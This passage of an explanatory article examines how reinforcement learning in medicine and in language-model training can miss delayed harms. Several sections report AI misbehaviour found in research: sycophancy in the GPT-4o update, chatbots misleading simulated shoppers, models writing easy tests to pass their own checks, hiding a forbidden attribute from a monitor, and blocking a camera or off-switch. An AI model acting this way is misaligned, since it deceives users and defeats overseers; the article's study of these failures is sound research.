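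The 0.7 is itself a judgement, and people who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than others expect. Adding up the years also doesn't show who suffers the harm. Songserm, Pitakaso and colleagues (2026) therefore avoid setting a single price in *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They applied reinforcement learning to the health budget of a Thai region with 4.6 million people, using a related measure, disability-adjusted life years, which they call a partial indicator. Their system produced 127 ways to divide the budget, none of which beat another on health, cost and equality all at once, and they left the choice to officials.

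A hospital could do the same with the invented drug by showing a committee of doctors and patients the three options: 160 lives saved and 25 hands lost, 180 and 45, or 185 and 70. The committee would still be deciding how many lost hands to accept to save another life, but it would know the outcomes of each option before choosing.

The discount factor also puts a price on later harm. The 3% a year that health economists use reflects a judgement about how much later health should matter, whereas designers often choose a lower discount factor just to keep training stable. One term in Li and colleagues' error bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is 1,000 for their monthly factor of 0.9. With the monthly equivalent of 3% a year, about 0.9975, it would be roughly 67 million. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows why designers avoid factors so close to 1.

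The choice of discount rate strongly affects how much a lasting injury counts. Losing 0.2 quality-adjusted life years annually for 20 years amounts to a loss of about 3.0 when discounted at 3% a year, but only about 0.17 with a monthly discount factor of 0.9. The designer can avoid most of this conflict by calculating the 3.0 in advance and subtracting it from the reward when the injury happens. The discount factor used in training then applies only to the delay before the injury, not to the 20 years the patient lives with it.

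## Can a policy be kept away from states with no recovery?

A penalty or a limit on expected harm lets a policy accept some injuries in exchange for some benefit. Another approach is to look for the point after which no treatment can save the patient, and warn doctors about treatments that lead there. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this called *dead-end discovery*. The method looks for treatments to avoid, and hospital records may contain enough deaths to identify them. It doesn't try to find the best treatment, because the records seldom contain enough alternatives to determine which one is best.

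### Dead-ends and rescue states

A *dead-end* is a state from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do next. Death may come much later, and every state on the way to it is also a dead-end. In MIT EECS's *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, a university news article, Killian compares this to driving, where you are in a dead end as soon as you turn away from the other route, even before the road stops.

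In a *rescue state*, at least one treatment is certain to lead either to recovery or to another rescue state. A patient in a rescue state can still die if doctors choose the wrong treatment, whereas no choice can save a patient in a dead-end. Most patients are in neither kind of state.

The method trains on two copies of the decision problem, both without discounting (γ = 1). In the first, the reward is −1 when the patient dies and 0 otherwise. In the second, it is +1 when the patient recovers and 0 otherwise.

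In the first copy, every stay has a return of −1 or 0, so the expected return is minus the probability of death. The optimal value $Q_D^*(s,a)$ assumes that the best possible treatments follow treatment $a$, so $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the lowest probability of death that doctors can still achieve after giving $a$. With discounting, it would no longer equal this probability, because a certain but distant death would not have a value of −1.

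For any given state and treatment, Fatemi and colleagues split this probability into three parts:

$$-Q_D^* = P_D + F_D + M_D$$

$P_D$ is the chance that the treatment puts the patient in a dead-end, and $F_D$ is the chance that the patient dies at the next step. $M_D$ is the chance that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best care.

The aim is a property called *treatment security*. If a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death with probability at least $\lambda$, the policy should choose it with probability at most $1-\lambda$. Nobody knows $P_D$ and $F_D$, but an algorithm can estimate $Q_D^*$. Since $M_D$ can't be negative,

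$$1 + Q_D^*(s,a) \;\le\; 1 - \big[P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a)\big] \;\le\; 1 - \lambda$$

A policy is therefore secure if it never chooses a treatment with probability greater than $1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$.

Here is an invented patient with three possible doses. In the "fragile" state, even the best care loses one patient in four.

| Dose | Dies at once | Dead-end | Fragile | Recovers | Lowest chance of death | Ceiling, 1 + Q_D |
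| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 5% | 55% | 20% | 20% | 65% | 35% |
| Medium | 2% | 8% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Low | 5% | 15% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 70% |

If a policy gave the high dose to half of such patients, it would have to cut that share to 35% or less.

Taken literally, though, the rule is strange. It still allows the high dose for a third of patients when a much safer one is available. It also caps the best dose at 80% of patients, so at least a fifth must get something worse, and the lowest achievable mortality rises from 20% to 22%. In a true dead-end, every treatment's ceiling is zero, but doctors must do something, even if they only keep the patient comfortable. Fatemi and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on real patients by flagging treatments whose estimated values fell below a threshold, rather than assigning treatments by these ceilings.

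The approach makes learning easier because every state that follows a dead-end is also a dead-end, so the algorithm can learn a dead-end's value without knowing the best later treatment. Fatemi and colleagues argue that this makes the problem exponentially smaller than finding the best policy, at least when a program stores each value separately in a table.

### What the 12% depends on

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. As in the AI Clinician, each action was one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and each time step lasted four hours. One neural network estimated $Q_D$ and another estimated $Q_R$, the highest achievable probability of recovery. If every stay ends in either death or recovery, the exact values satisfy $Q_R^* = 1 + Q_D^*$, so the second network is mainly a check on the first.

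A treatment got a red flag if $Q_D$ was at or below −0.25 and $Q_R$ was at or below 0.75. A patient's state got one if the median values across all 25 treatments passed the same thresholds. These are the results for the test patients:

| Hours before the end of the record | Treatments flagged, patients who died | Treatments flagged, survivors | States flagged, patients who died | States flagged, survivors |
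| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

The second row is the source of the paper's best-known finding, that 12% of treatments given to patients who died reduced their chances of survival. Fatemi and colleagues give 11% in another copy of the paper. The percentages in that row fit 30 flagged treatments among 246 patients, so the finding is based on few cases.

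The results also depend on the threshold. A red flag means an estimated risk of death of at least 25%, while the risk in a true dead-end is 100%. In a toy maze where the researchers knew every dead-end, they could use a much stricter threshold of −0.7. For the hospital data, a looser "yellow" threshold of −0.15 would flag another 10.6% of the treatments given 24 hours before the end. Fatemi and colleagues chose the thresholds from histograms of the same test patients they used to report the results, which probably makes the error rates look a little too good. The training batches also included extra deaths to make up for their rarity, so the networks' outputs may overstate the true probabilities.

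A more serious problem is that a flag shows that death was fairly likely after the treatment, not that the treatment did harm. At 24 hours, the median treatment also looked dangerous for 10.6% of the patients who died, so many of the flags may mark very ill patients. Xu and colleagues found that a policy trained only on survival matched survivors' treatment less closely than policies trained on other rewards did. This fits their warning about superstitious learning, which may also apply to dead-end discovery because it too trains on the outcome alone.

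Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and non-survivors had similar organ-failure scores before their first flag, and that the treatments they received had worse estimated values than the safest fifth of the available options. Both points help, but similar scores don't rule out unrecorded differences, as Rhee's stroke study showed. The estimates for the safer options come from the same networks, which may have had few examples of those treatments in similar patients.

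The study also counts a case as a death when doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors withdraw care from everyone in a certain condition, the records will contain no recoveries from it, and the algorithm will label the condition a dead-end even if longer treatment would have saved some of those patients.

The paper also reports that the estimated values captured serious deterioration 4 to 8 hours before doctors intervened. This claim is based on the average course of 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors around their first flag. But in the detailed results, the values turn 4 to 8 hours before the *flag*, and a figure caption places a sharp increase in fluids and vasopressors at the same point. If so, doctors were already responding when the values turned. Either way, the lead is only one or two steps, since each step lasts four hours.

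Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, the researchers' summary of their work, suggests that reducing sepsis deaths this way could save tens of thousands of people. That could happen only if the flagged treatments caused deaths and doctors had better alternatives. The summary also warns against clinical use and notes that nobody has studied how the flags would affect doctors or patients.

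### An earlier alarm

In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) estimated the full distribution of returns rather than only the expected return. They based the alarm on conditional value at risk, the worst-case average from the previous section. That average is never higher than the ordinary one, so the security rule still holds and alarms come sooner.

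They tested this on 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database. The alarms came 10 hours earlier on average than with the original method. The alarms also came earlier for survivors, so earlier alarms alone don't show that the new method is better at identifying who will die.

When the return can only be −1 or 0, averaging over the worst cases should add no information beyond the probability of death. If that probability is $p$, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ is $-\min(1, p/\alpha)$. For $\alpha$ = 0.1, a 5% risk of death scores −0.5. Killian and colleagues set the new alarm at −0.5 and the old one at −0.15 in their version of the toy maze. If the estimates are exact, these thresholds correspond to risks of 5% and 15%, so the new alarm would naturally go off first.

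A comparison across all thresholds is fairer. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the original method ranked the one who died as higher-risk about 66% of the time, compared with 79% for the new method. Killian and colleagues had also added the penalty used in conservative Q-learning to the new method. The original method with that penalty and the distributional version without it both reached 77%. The improvement therefore seems more likely to come from better training than from attention to the worst cases. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about individual treatments.

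Killian's project page, *safety critical offline rl*, lists only these two papers on the method. The most closely related recent work is *SAFER* (2025), which recommends treatments while controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of its accepted recommendations that are wrong. It addresses unreliable recommendations rather than states with no recovery.

### Bad outcomes after the record closes

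Dead-end discovery can only warn about recorded outcomes. In the 2021 study, the data ran from 24 hours before the presumed onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, and a death counted only if it came within 48 hours of the last observation. A patient who died two weeks later, or who left hospital after losing their fingers, therefore counted as a recovery, with a reward of +1.

A hospital with longer follow-up could choose a different bad outcome, such as amputation within 90 days. The theory would still apply, and gangrene would be a natural dead-end, since dead tissue doesn't recover. But MIMIC-III might contain only about 15 such cases for the algorithm to learn from. Giving −1 for either death or amputation would also treat them as equally bad. Separate networks would avoid that, but someone would then have to weigh one risk against the other.

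### Penalties for lost options

Some researchers have tried to protect against harms that nobody thought to list. They penalise a system for making things impossible, without specifying which things matter.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the state $s$ after an action with a baseline state $s'$, such as the state that would have followed if the system had done nothing. Their measure of the damage is

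$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\ 0\big)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states and $R(s;x)$ measures how easily the system can get from $s$ to $x$, from 0 (impossible) to 1. The training reward is the ordinary reward minus $\beta$ times this average loss. Using a penalty rather than a ban lets the system do irreversible things when the reward is large enough. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of breaking eggs to make an omelette.

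They tested several versions in tiny grid worlds, and the failures are instructive:

- *Sushi on a conveyor belt.* When the baseline was the starting state, the program took the dish off the belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating is irreversible.
- *A vase about to fall off a belt.* When the baseline was a world in which the program had never acted, some versions rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put it back to break.
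- *A box in the way.* A simpler measure gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible move, so the program had no reason to avoid pushing the box into a corner for good.

Relative reachability avoided all three failures when the baseline was doing nothing for only the latest step. But the researchers set $\beta$ using a performance score hidden from the program. A hospital facing an unlisted harm would have no such score. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is impractical for anything much larger than a grid.

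Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure lost options by goals instead of states. They give the program extra goals, in the form of reward functions, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them. In five grid worlds, as few as five random goals were enough to discourage side effects, which suggests that actions that damage one goal tend to damage many others. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, report that a single random goal helped a program avoid many side effects in larger simulations. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) applies a similar idea to tasks the program might have to do later. In medicine, that could mean protecting a patient's kidneys so that the patient can still take a drug they may need next year.

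One of the 2019 failures is directly relevant to delayed harm. In that grid world, the program shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch should incur a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the experiment's γ of 0.996. The simplest version of the method gives a penalty of only 1, because it compares acting now with waiting one step, after which the program could still disable the switch. To measure the full effect, a designer needs a model that projects both choices further ahead.

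### Irreversible treatment that is right

Surgery is a hard test for these penalties because it is irreversible and often saves lives. Suppose a patient has an infected foot, and the only possible states are infected, well with both feet, well with one foot, and dead. Antibiotics have a 20% chance of clearing the infection, and amputation is certain to clear it.

Compared with doing nothing for one step, amputation rules out two states. The patient can no longer be infected (a loss of 1) or get well with both feet (a loss of 0.2), so the relative-reachability penalty is 1.2 ÷ 4, or 0.30. If antibiotics cured the infection instead, the penalty would be 0.25, because a cure also makes the infected state unreachable. The formula therefore barely distinguishes losing a foot from being cured. A large reward for survival would still favour the operation, but the penalty gives little help in deciding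 when surgery is good.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback. That would fix the example, but someone would again have to say which outcomes matter. Turner and colleagues' measure also penalises gains as well as losses, which is a drawback in medicine. They penalise both so that a program would have no incentive to resist being switched off, but a treatment that restored a patient's sight could incur as large a penalty as one that destroyed it.

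The choice of baseline matters even more. If the infected patient would die after 12 four-hour steps without treatment, and the designer projects both choices forward with γ = 0.99, the penalty for amputation falls from 0.30 to about 0.03. That seems right, because the untreated patient would soon have lost every option. But the same reasoning removes almost all of the penalty for vasopressor injuries. An untreated patient in septic shock is likely to die, and so would lose the chance to recover with all ten fingers anyway. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same flaw with a car on a winding road, where the driving system gets no penalty for spilling coffee because doing nothing would lead to a crash.

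Usual care would be a better baseline for a hospital than no treatment. A policy would then be penalized for removing options that usual care would have preserved, but not for injuries that usual care also causes. Estimating which options each treatment removes would still be difficult, because a hospital has only its records, not the simulators used in these experiments.

The penalty also depends on what the recorded state includes. The 44 measurements in the 2021 sepsis study include heart rate, lactate and urine output, but nothing about hands or feet. Losing a finger would not make any state defined by those measurements unreachable, so the penalty for it would be zero. For these methods to penalize the loss of a finger, the designer doesn't have to specify that it is bad, but the recorded state must include it.

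## Does the same gap appear when language models are trained on ratings or correct answers?

Developers often finish training a language model with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and that prediction becomes the reward. People usually judge the answers right after the conversation, before anyone has acted on the advice. Suppose a patient asks whether they can skip a follow-up blood test, and the model says yes. The patient may rate the answer highly right away, but any kidney damage will appear months after the rating has been used in training.

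This is the same gap as in the insulin pump whose episode ended at midnight. Ratings add a further problem, because a language model can raise its rating by making the user more optimistic, whereas the pump can improve a glucose reading only by changing the patient's glucose.

### Rating advice after its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define two ways of valuing advice. Let $s$ be the true state of the world after the conversation, $z$ the user's state of mind, and $EU(s,z)$ the benefit the user can expect from then on. The *foresight value* averages this benefit over what the user now believes, $b$. The *hindsight value* averages it over the beliefs of a separate world model, $P^W$:

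$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Suppose a television is worth +1 to a customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't, and the set on offer doesn't. If the customer thinks the chances are even, the foresight value of buying it is 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that the set is 8K and the customer becomes 95% sure, the foresight value rises to 0.9. The hindsight value of buying it is −1 whatever the chatbot claims.

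In Liang and colleagues' method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a choice, and the evaluator judges the service only after a language model has simulated what happens next. They tested it on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, but not in a medical setting. In each setting, the customer chose among three options, and only the chatbot could see the full table of features. The chatbots were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and the evaluator, and also simulated what happened after the choice. Each setting had 10,000 training comparisons.

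True utility was 0 if the customer chose nothing and −1 if the choice lacked the feature they needed. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price they paid. These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Evaluator judges | Satisfaction | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
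| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| DPO | Right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | +0.18 |

Training on immediate judgements raised satisfaction but lowered true utility. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed. On average, customers would have been better off buying nothing. PPO, which keeps generating new answers and scoring them, lowered utility more than DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons. The restaurant and course settings showed the same pattern.

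Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, half for each version of a Llama-3-8B chatbot, to make one imaginary purchase each:

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a company comparing the two chatbots that way would have found nothing wrong with the worse one.

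Liang and colleagues argue that the world model can be inaccurate as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, because misleading the customer then doesn't increase the chatbot's reward. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, true utility under PPO was still +0.12. In the shopping task, though, the outcome was a fact in a product table. A medical version would have to predict whether a drug will damage a patient's kidneys months later. If the simulator leaves out that injury, hindsight ratings won't reflect it, even if the simulator's errors are independent of what the chatbot said.

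The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that looking ahead $N$ steps leaves an error of at most $\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)/(1-\gamma)$ when comparing two policies, where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If each day is worth between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99 per day, the error after simulating 90 days could still be as large as 40 points out of a possible 100. Reducing that limit to below 5 points would take about ten months of simulated time.

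In one failure, the hindsight-trained chatbot recommended a $950 dishwasher and didn't mention another suitable one at $770. The simulated customer learned only about the item they had bought, so the evaluator could not penalise the omission. Similarly, a patient who does fairly well on one drug may never learn that another would have spared them a side effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

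OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Within days, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment. The episode fits Liang and colleagues' account, but it can't show how much of the damage came from the ratings.

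The update also generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive user signals, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI recognised the problem within two days and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It could act that fast because flattery is visible in the text. If the model had instead persuaded people to stop taking blood-pressure tablets, two days of monitoring would have missed most of the resulting strokes, because they would have happened much later.

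OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would detect advice that people come to regret, but a person can be satisfied for years while their blood pressure goes untreated. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), a position paper, proposes an optional mode trained on later results such as reduced regret and sustained progress towards the user's goals. Measuring regret can also miss harms, because a patient may never find out what caused their kidney disease. In the shopping study, by contrast, buyers could regret a purchase because the researchers told them whether it met their needs.

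Measuring welfare directly would mean deciding what counts as welfare. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that this could be paternalistic, because what people want in the moment may conflict with what is good for them, and ideas of well-being differ between cultures. It argues that developers should state whose welfare they are optimising and over what period.

### Medical versions

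Medical researchers have built rewards that measure more than whether the patient liked the conversation, but the ones described here are still given before any treatment takes effect. *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025) trains a small model to explain hospital discharge notes. After each conversation, a simulated patient takes a quiz on the note, and the score determines the reward. The quiz measures what the patient understood, so a chatbot can't earn the reward through charm alone, but the reward doesn't depend on what patients do at home.

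The most ambitious project, Google's *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated telehealth visits of up to 60 messages. Another language model played the patient, and a third model graded the finished visit. The grade ran from 0 to 3, with a third of the weight on the management plan and two ninths on the diagnosis. Each critical safety failure subtracted between 1 and 3 points, so a single failure could cancel a perfect grade.

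With simulated patients who played down their symptoms or resisted advice, training raised diagnostic accuracy from 81% to 88% and cut missed warning signs by 31%. Clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 comparisons.

In one training case, a woman has swollen lips caused by lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug she started two weeks earlier, and she names the drug only if asked. The model asks, makes the diagnosis, stops the lisinopril and suggests another type of drug, and the visit ends. The simulator doesn't model the effects of treatment, so the grader judges the plan against the case notes. Training can therefore teach the model to recognise a delayed harm from someone else's prescription, but it never includes delayed harms from the model's own prescriptions.

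### Rewarding the correct final decision

A designer can avoid the problem of flattery by rewarding correct decisions instead of ratings. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested this in three simulated tasks, using MedGemma-4B, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters:

| Task | What is hidden | Findings the model can ask about | Possible decisions |
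| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refilling a prescription | Severity of risk | 12 | 5 |
| Diagnosing acute chest or abdominal pain | Severity of illness | 18 | 5 |
| Choosing the intensity of anticoagulant treatment | Risks of clotting and bleeding | 6 | 3 |

The model asks about one finding at a time, such as whether an ECG shows poor blood flow to the heart, and then commits to a decision. The reward is

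$$R = U[\mu][a] - 0.03\,n$$

where $U[\mu][a]$ is the value of decision $a$ for a patient with hidden condition $\mu$, and $n$ is the number of questions. The simulator knows the patient's true condition, so a missed emergency lowers the reward immediately. In effect, Murphy and Saenz remove the delay and test whether a language model then learns to investigate properly.

They trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each case the model produces eight conversations, and training makes the choices in the higher-reward conversations more likely. Every question in a conversation shares the same final reward, so the reward doesn't show which questions helped, much as in the patient records discussed earlier. For comparison, Murphy and Saenz calculated the best possible strategy, which they call the oracle. In the diagnostic task, the oracle asks an average of 3.9 questions.

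In one emergency, the oracle asks four questions, chooses emergency treatment and earns 0.83. The model trained only on final reward most often asked one question and admitted the patient without emergency treatment, which earned 0.17. Compared with the oracle, the model gained 0.09 by asking fewer questions but lost 0.75 by making a worse decision.

Yet its average reward went up. These are the results on 60 new cases, scored on the final reward alone:

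| Diagnostic policy | Average reward | Average reward, emergencies | Moderate cases solved | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Final reward only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Added credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Separate training for asking and deciding, best checkpoint | 0.329 | 0.248 | 63% | 4.4 |
| Separate training for asking and deciding, final checkpoint | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

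(A case counts as solved if at least one of 12 attempts comes within 0.03 of the oracle's reward, so these percentages say little about how reliable a single conversation would be. The second and third rows are averages over three training runs, and the others come from one run each.)

Training on the final reward raised the average by 0.034, of which about 0.02 came from asking fewer questions. Results on the emergencies got worse, but these were only 2 of the 60 cases, so the decline lowered the average by about 0.002.

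Two patients are also far too few to establish that this training fails on emergencies. Before training, the model could solve one of the two cases. After training on final reward alone, one of the three runs could no longer solve it, while the other two still could. Murphy and Saenz call this an illustration rather than a precise estimate.

The refill task, in which seven of the 60 patients were high-risk, gives some evidence of the same gap. The model first learned from examples of careful questioning, then from reinforcement learning on the final reward. Reinforcement learning raised the average reward from 0.318 to 0.431 and cut the average number of questions from 2.8 to 1.3, but the average reward for high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. When training also gave credit for informative questions, the high-risk average was barely better, at 0.043.

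### Paying for informative questions

Murphy and Saenz calculate the extra credit from *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If $p_i$ is the probability of hidden condition $i$ given the answers so far, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. Each question earns λ times the amount by which its answer reduces $H$.

Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a mild, moderate or severe illness, so $H$ is 1.10. The answer to a question changes the probabilities to 10%, 20% and 70%, and $H$ falls to 0.80. With λ = 0.2, as in the diagnostic task, the reward for asking the question is 0.06, twice the penalty for asking it.

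The credits in a conversation add up to λ times the total fall in uncertainty. This resembles the shaping reward of Ng and colleagues, but nothing subtracts the total at the end, so the extra credit can change which policy is best. It also rewards knowledge that makes no difference to treatment, such as whether an illness is mild or moderate when both call for the same drug.

The anticoagulant task shows how much the size of λ matters. A useful question there reduced entropy by about 0.33, so it paid for itself only if λ was above roughly 0.09:

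| λ | Questions | Average reward | Average reward, high clotting risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.40 | −0.012 | 0.627 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 | 0.446 |

The oracle asks about 2.8 questions, and the policy trained with λ = 0.1 asked nearly the same number. But that policy earned less than the ones that asked too few, both overall and for patients at high risk of clots. Murphy and Saenz describe the policies that asked too few questions as exploiting the reward by treating aggressively on little information. They may be right, but the policy with λ = 0.1 had evidently not learned to use the answers well. Questions also could not improve results much in this task, because even the oracle beat the best fixed treatment by only 0.075.

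In the diagnostic task, the extra credit helped most clearly in the 35 moderate cases. It raised average reward slightly compared with training on the final reward alone, and the results of individual runs overlapped. The model still asked only about half as many questions as the oracle.

Murphy and Saenz also tried training the model separately to ask questions and to decide. At its best checkpoint, this version solved both emergencies but asked 4.4 questions per case. The share of harmless cases it solved fell from 48% to 4% because it kept investigating people who needed nothing. Murphy and Saenz chose that checkpoint using the same cases they reported results on. By the end of training, the advantage in emergencies had disappeared and the model was asking 5.0 questions per case.

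Training can credit individual questions without making conversations longer. *PCQC* (2026) uses the full patient record during training to work out what each possible question would have revealed, including questions the model never asked. It reports an average diagnostic accuracy of 63.1% on four benchmarks, with 33.1% fewer questions than GRPO. These figures average over all patients, so they don't show whether the method protects rare cases.

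Reinforcement learning also failed to make up for emergencies missing from the examples the model first learned from. Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the emergencies from those examples and tested the resulting model on 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk. Its average reward was 0.337 overall but −0.285 on the high-risk cases. After training with credit for questions, the model made fewer very bad decisions and its high-risk average rose to 0.092, but the share of high-risk cases it solved in at least one of 12 attempts fell from 100% to 14%. When the researchers removed *all* the emergencies from the examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning would have had no successful attempts to reinforce.

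The patients are artificial, with yes-or-no findings, and no clinician has checked the values in $U$. Apart from the main diagnostic comparison, each result comes from a single training run of one small model. The study is evidence that a rising average can hide worse care, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens.

### Letting an overseer judge the future

Hindsight simulation tries to bring later consequences into the reward. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose almost the opposite, because a system that plans for later rewards can also learn to manipulate them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train a system to maximise only the reward for its current step, and rely on an overseer to judge how useful that step will be later:

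$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. MONA stands for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. One earlier remedy for delayed harm was to raise the discount factor towards 1. MONA instead sets it to 0, so a later harm counts only if the overseer foresees it.

MONA could prevent the problem described by Riachi and colleagues, in which a system might stop ordering blood tests to avoid bad results. Suppose a doctor's approval of ordering a test is worth 1 point, and there is a 30% chance of a bad result that subtracts 5 points the next day. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, ordering the test is worth 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5 points, so the system learns to skip it. Under MONA, the next day's penalty doesn't affect the decision to test, so ordering the test is worth 1 point.

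Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, none of them medical:

- *Programming.* A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.
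- *Loan decisions.* A language model summarised an application, leaving out a personal characteristic that it was supposed to ignore, and then decided from the summary. Ordinary training taught it to hide the characteristic in the tone of the summary, where a monitor didn't detect it. MONA scored about as well as possible without using the characteristic.
- *A grid world.* A program had to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the block go in. With a long enough planning horizon, the program learned to block the camera and score twice. MONA didn't learn to do this.

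When the researchers added errors to the overseer's approval in the grid world, the program needed a longer horizon to do the task properly, but lengthening it too far brought the cheating back.

MONA's main drawback is that a system won't learn a good strategy if its overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. This would be a serious restriction in intensive care, where reinforcement learning is used largely to find treatments that doctors haven't thought of. In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because people could probably still detect and correct those systems' cheating. They intended it for much more capable systems.

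MONA also can't fix bad behaviour that takes only one step. If an overseer prefers a flattering answer, MONA rewards the flattering answer, so it would not by itself have prevented the GPT-4o episode.

### Hindsight or foresight?

Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight simulation addresses sycophancy, but warn that feedback based on outcomes can bring back cheating over several steps. In a variant of the loan experiment, they based the approval of each summary on the decision that a second, fixed model made after reading it. The first model again learned to hide the forbidden characteristic in its summaries, because this led the second model to make decisions that scored better.

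Hindsight simulation has a similar weakness. The simulated customer decides after talking to the chatbot, so the chatbot can still influence which outcome the evaluator sees. The designers want the chatbot to steer customers to a suitable television, but the dishwasher case shows that it can also be rewarded for steering them away from information the evaluator will never check.

Hindsight looks more useful for a chatbot that answers a single medical question, because the main danger is that an answer the user likes will cause harm later. MONA's advantage grows when a system makes many decisions and can affect its own measurements, such as by choosing which tests to order. A system that only picks vasopressor doses has fewer ways to game its reward, although it could still exploit a badly chosen blood-pressure reward.

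Neither method can account for a harm that nobody predicts. Before CAST, an overseer would probably have approved of using drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, and a simulator built on doctors' beliefs would have predicted that patients would live longer. MONA doesn't let the results of the system's own actions determine its reward, but the overseer can commission research and use the findings. An overseer who had read CAST's results would have refused approval, but by then the drugs had killed patients in the trial.

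## Would testing before use reveal the harm?

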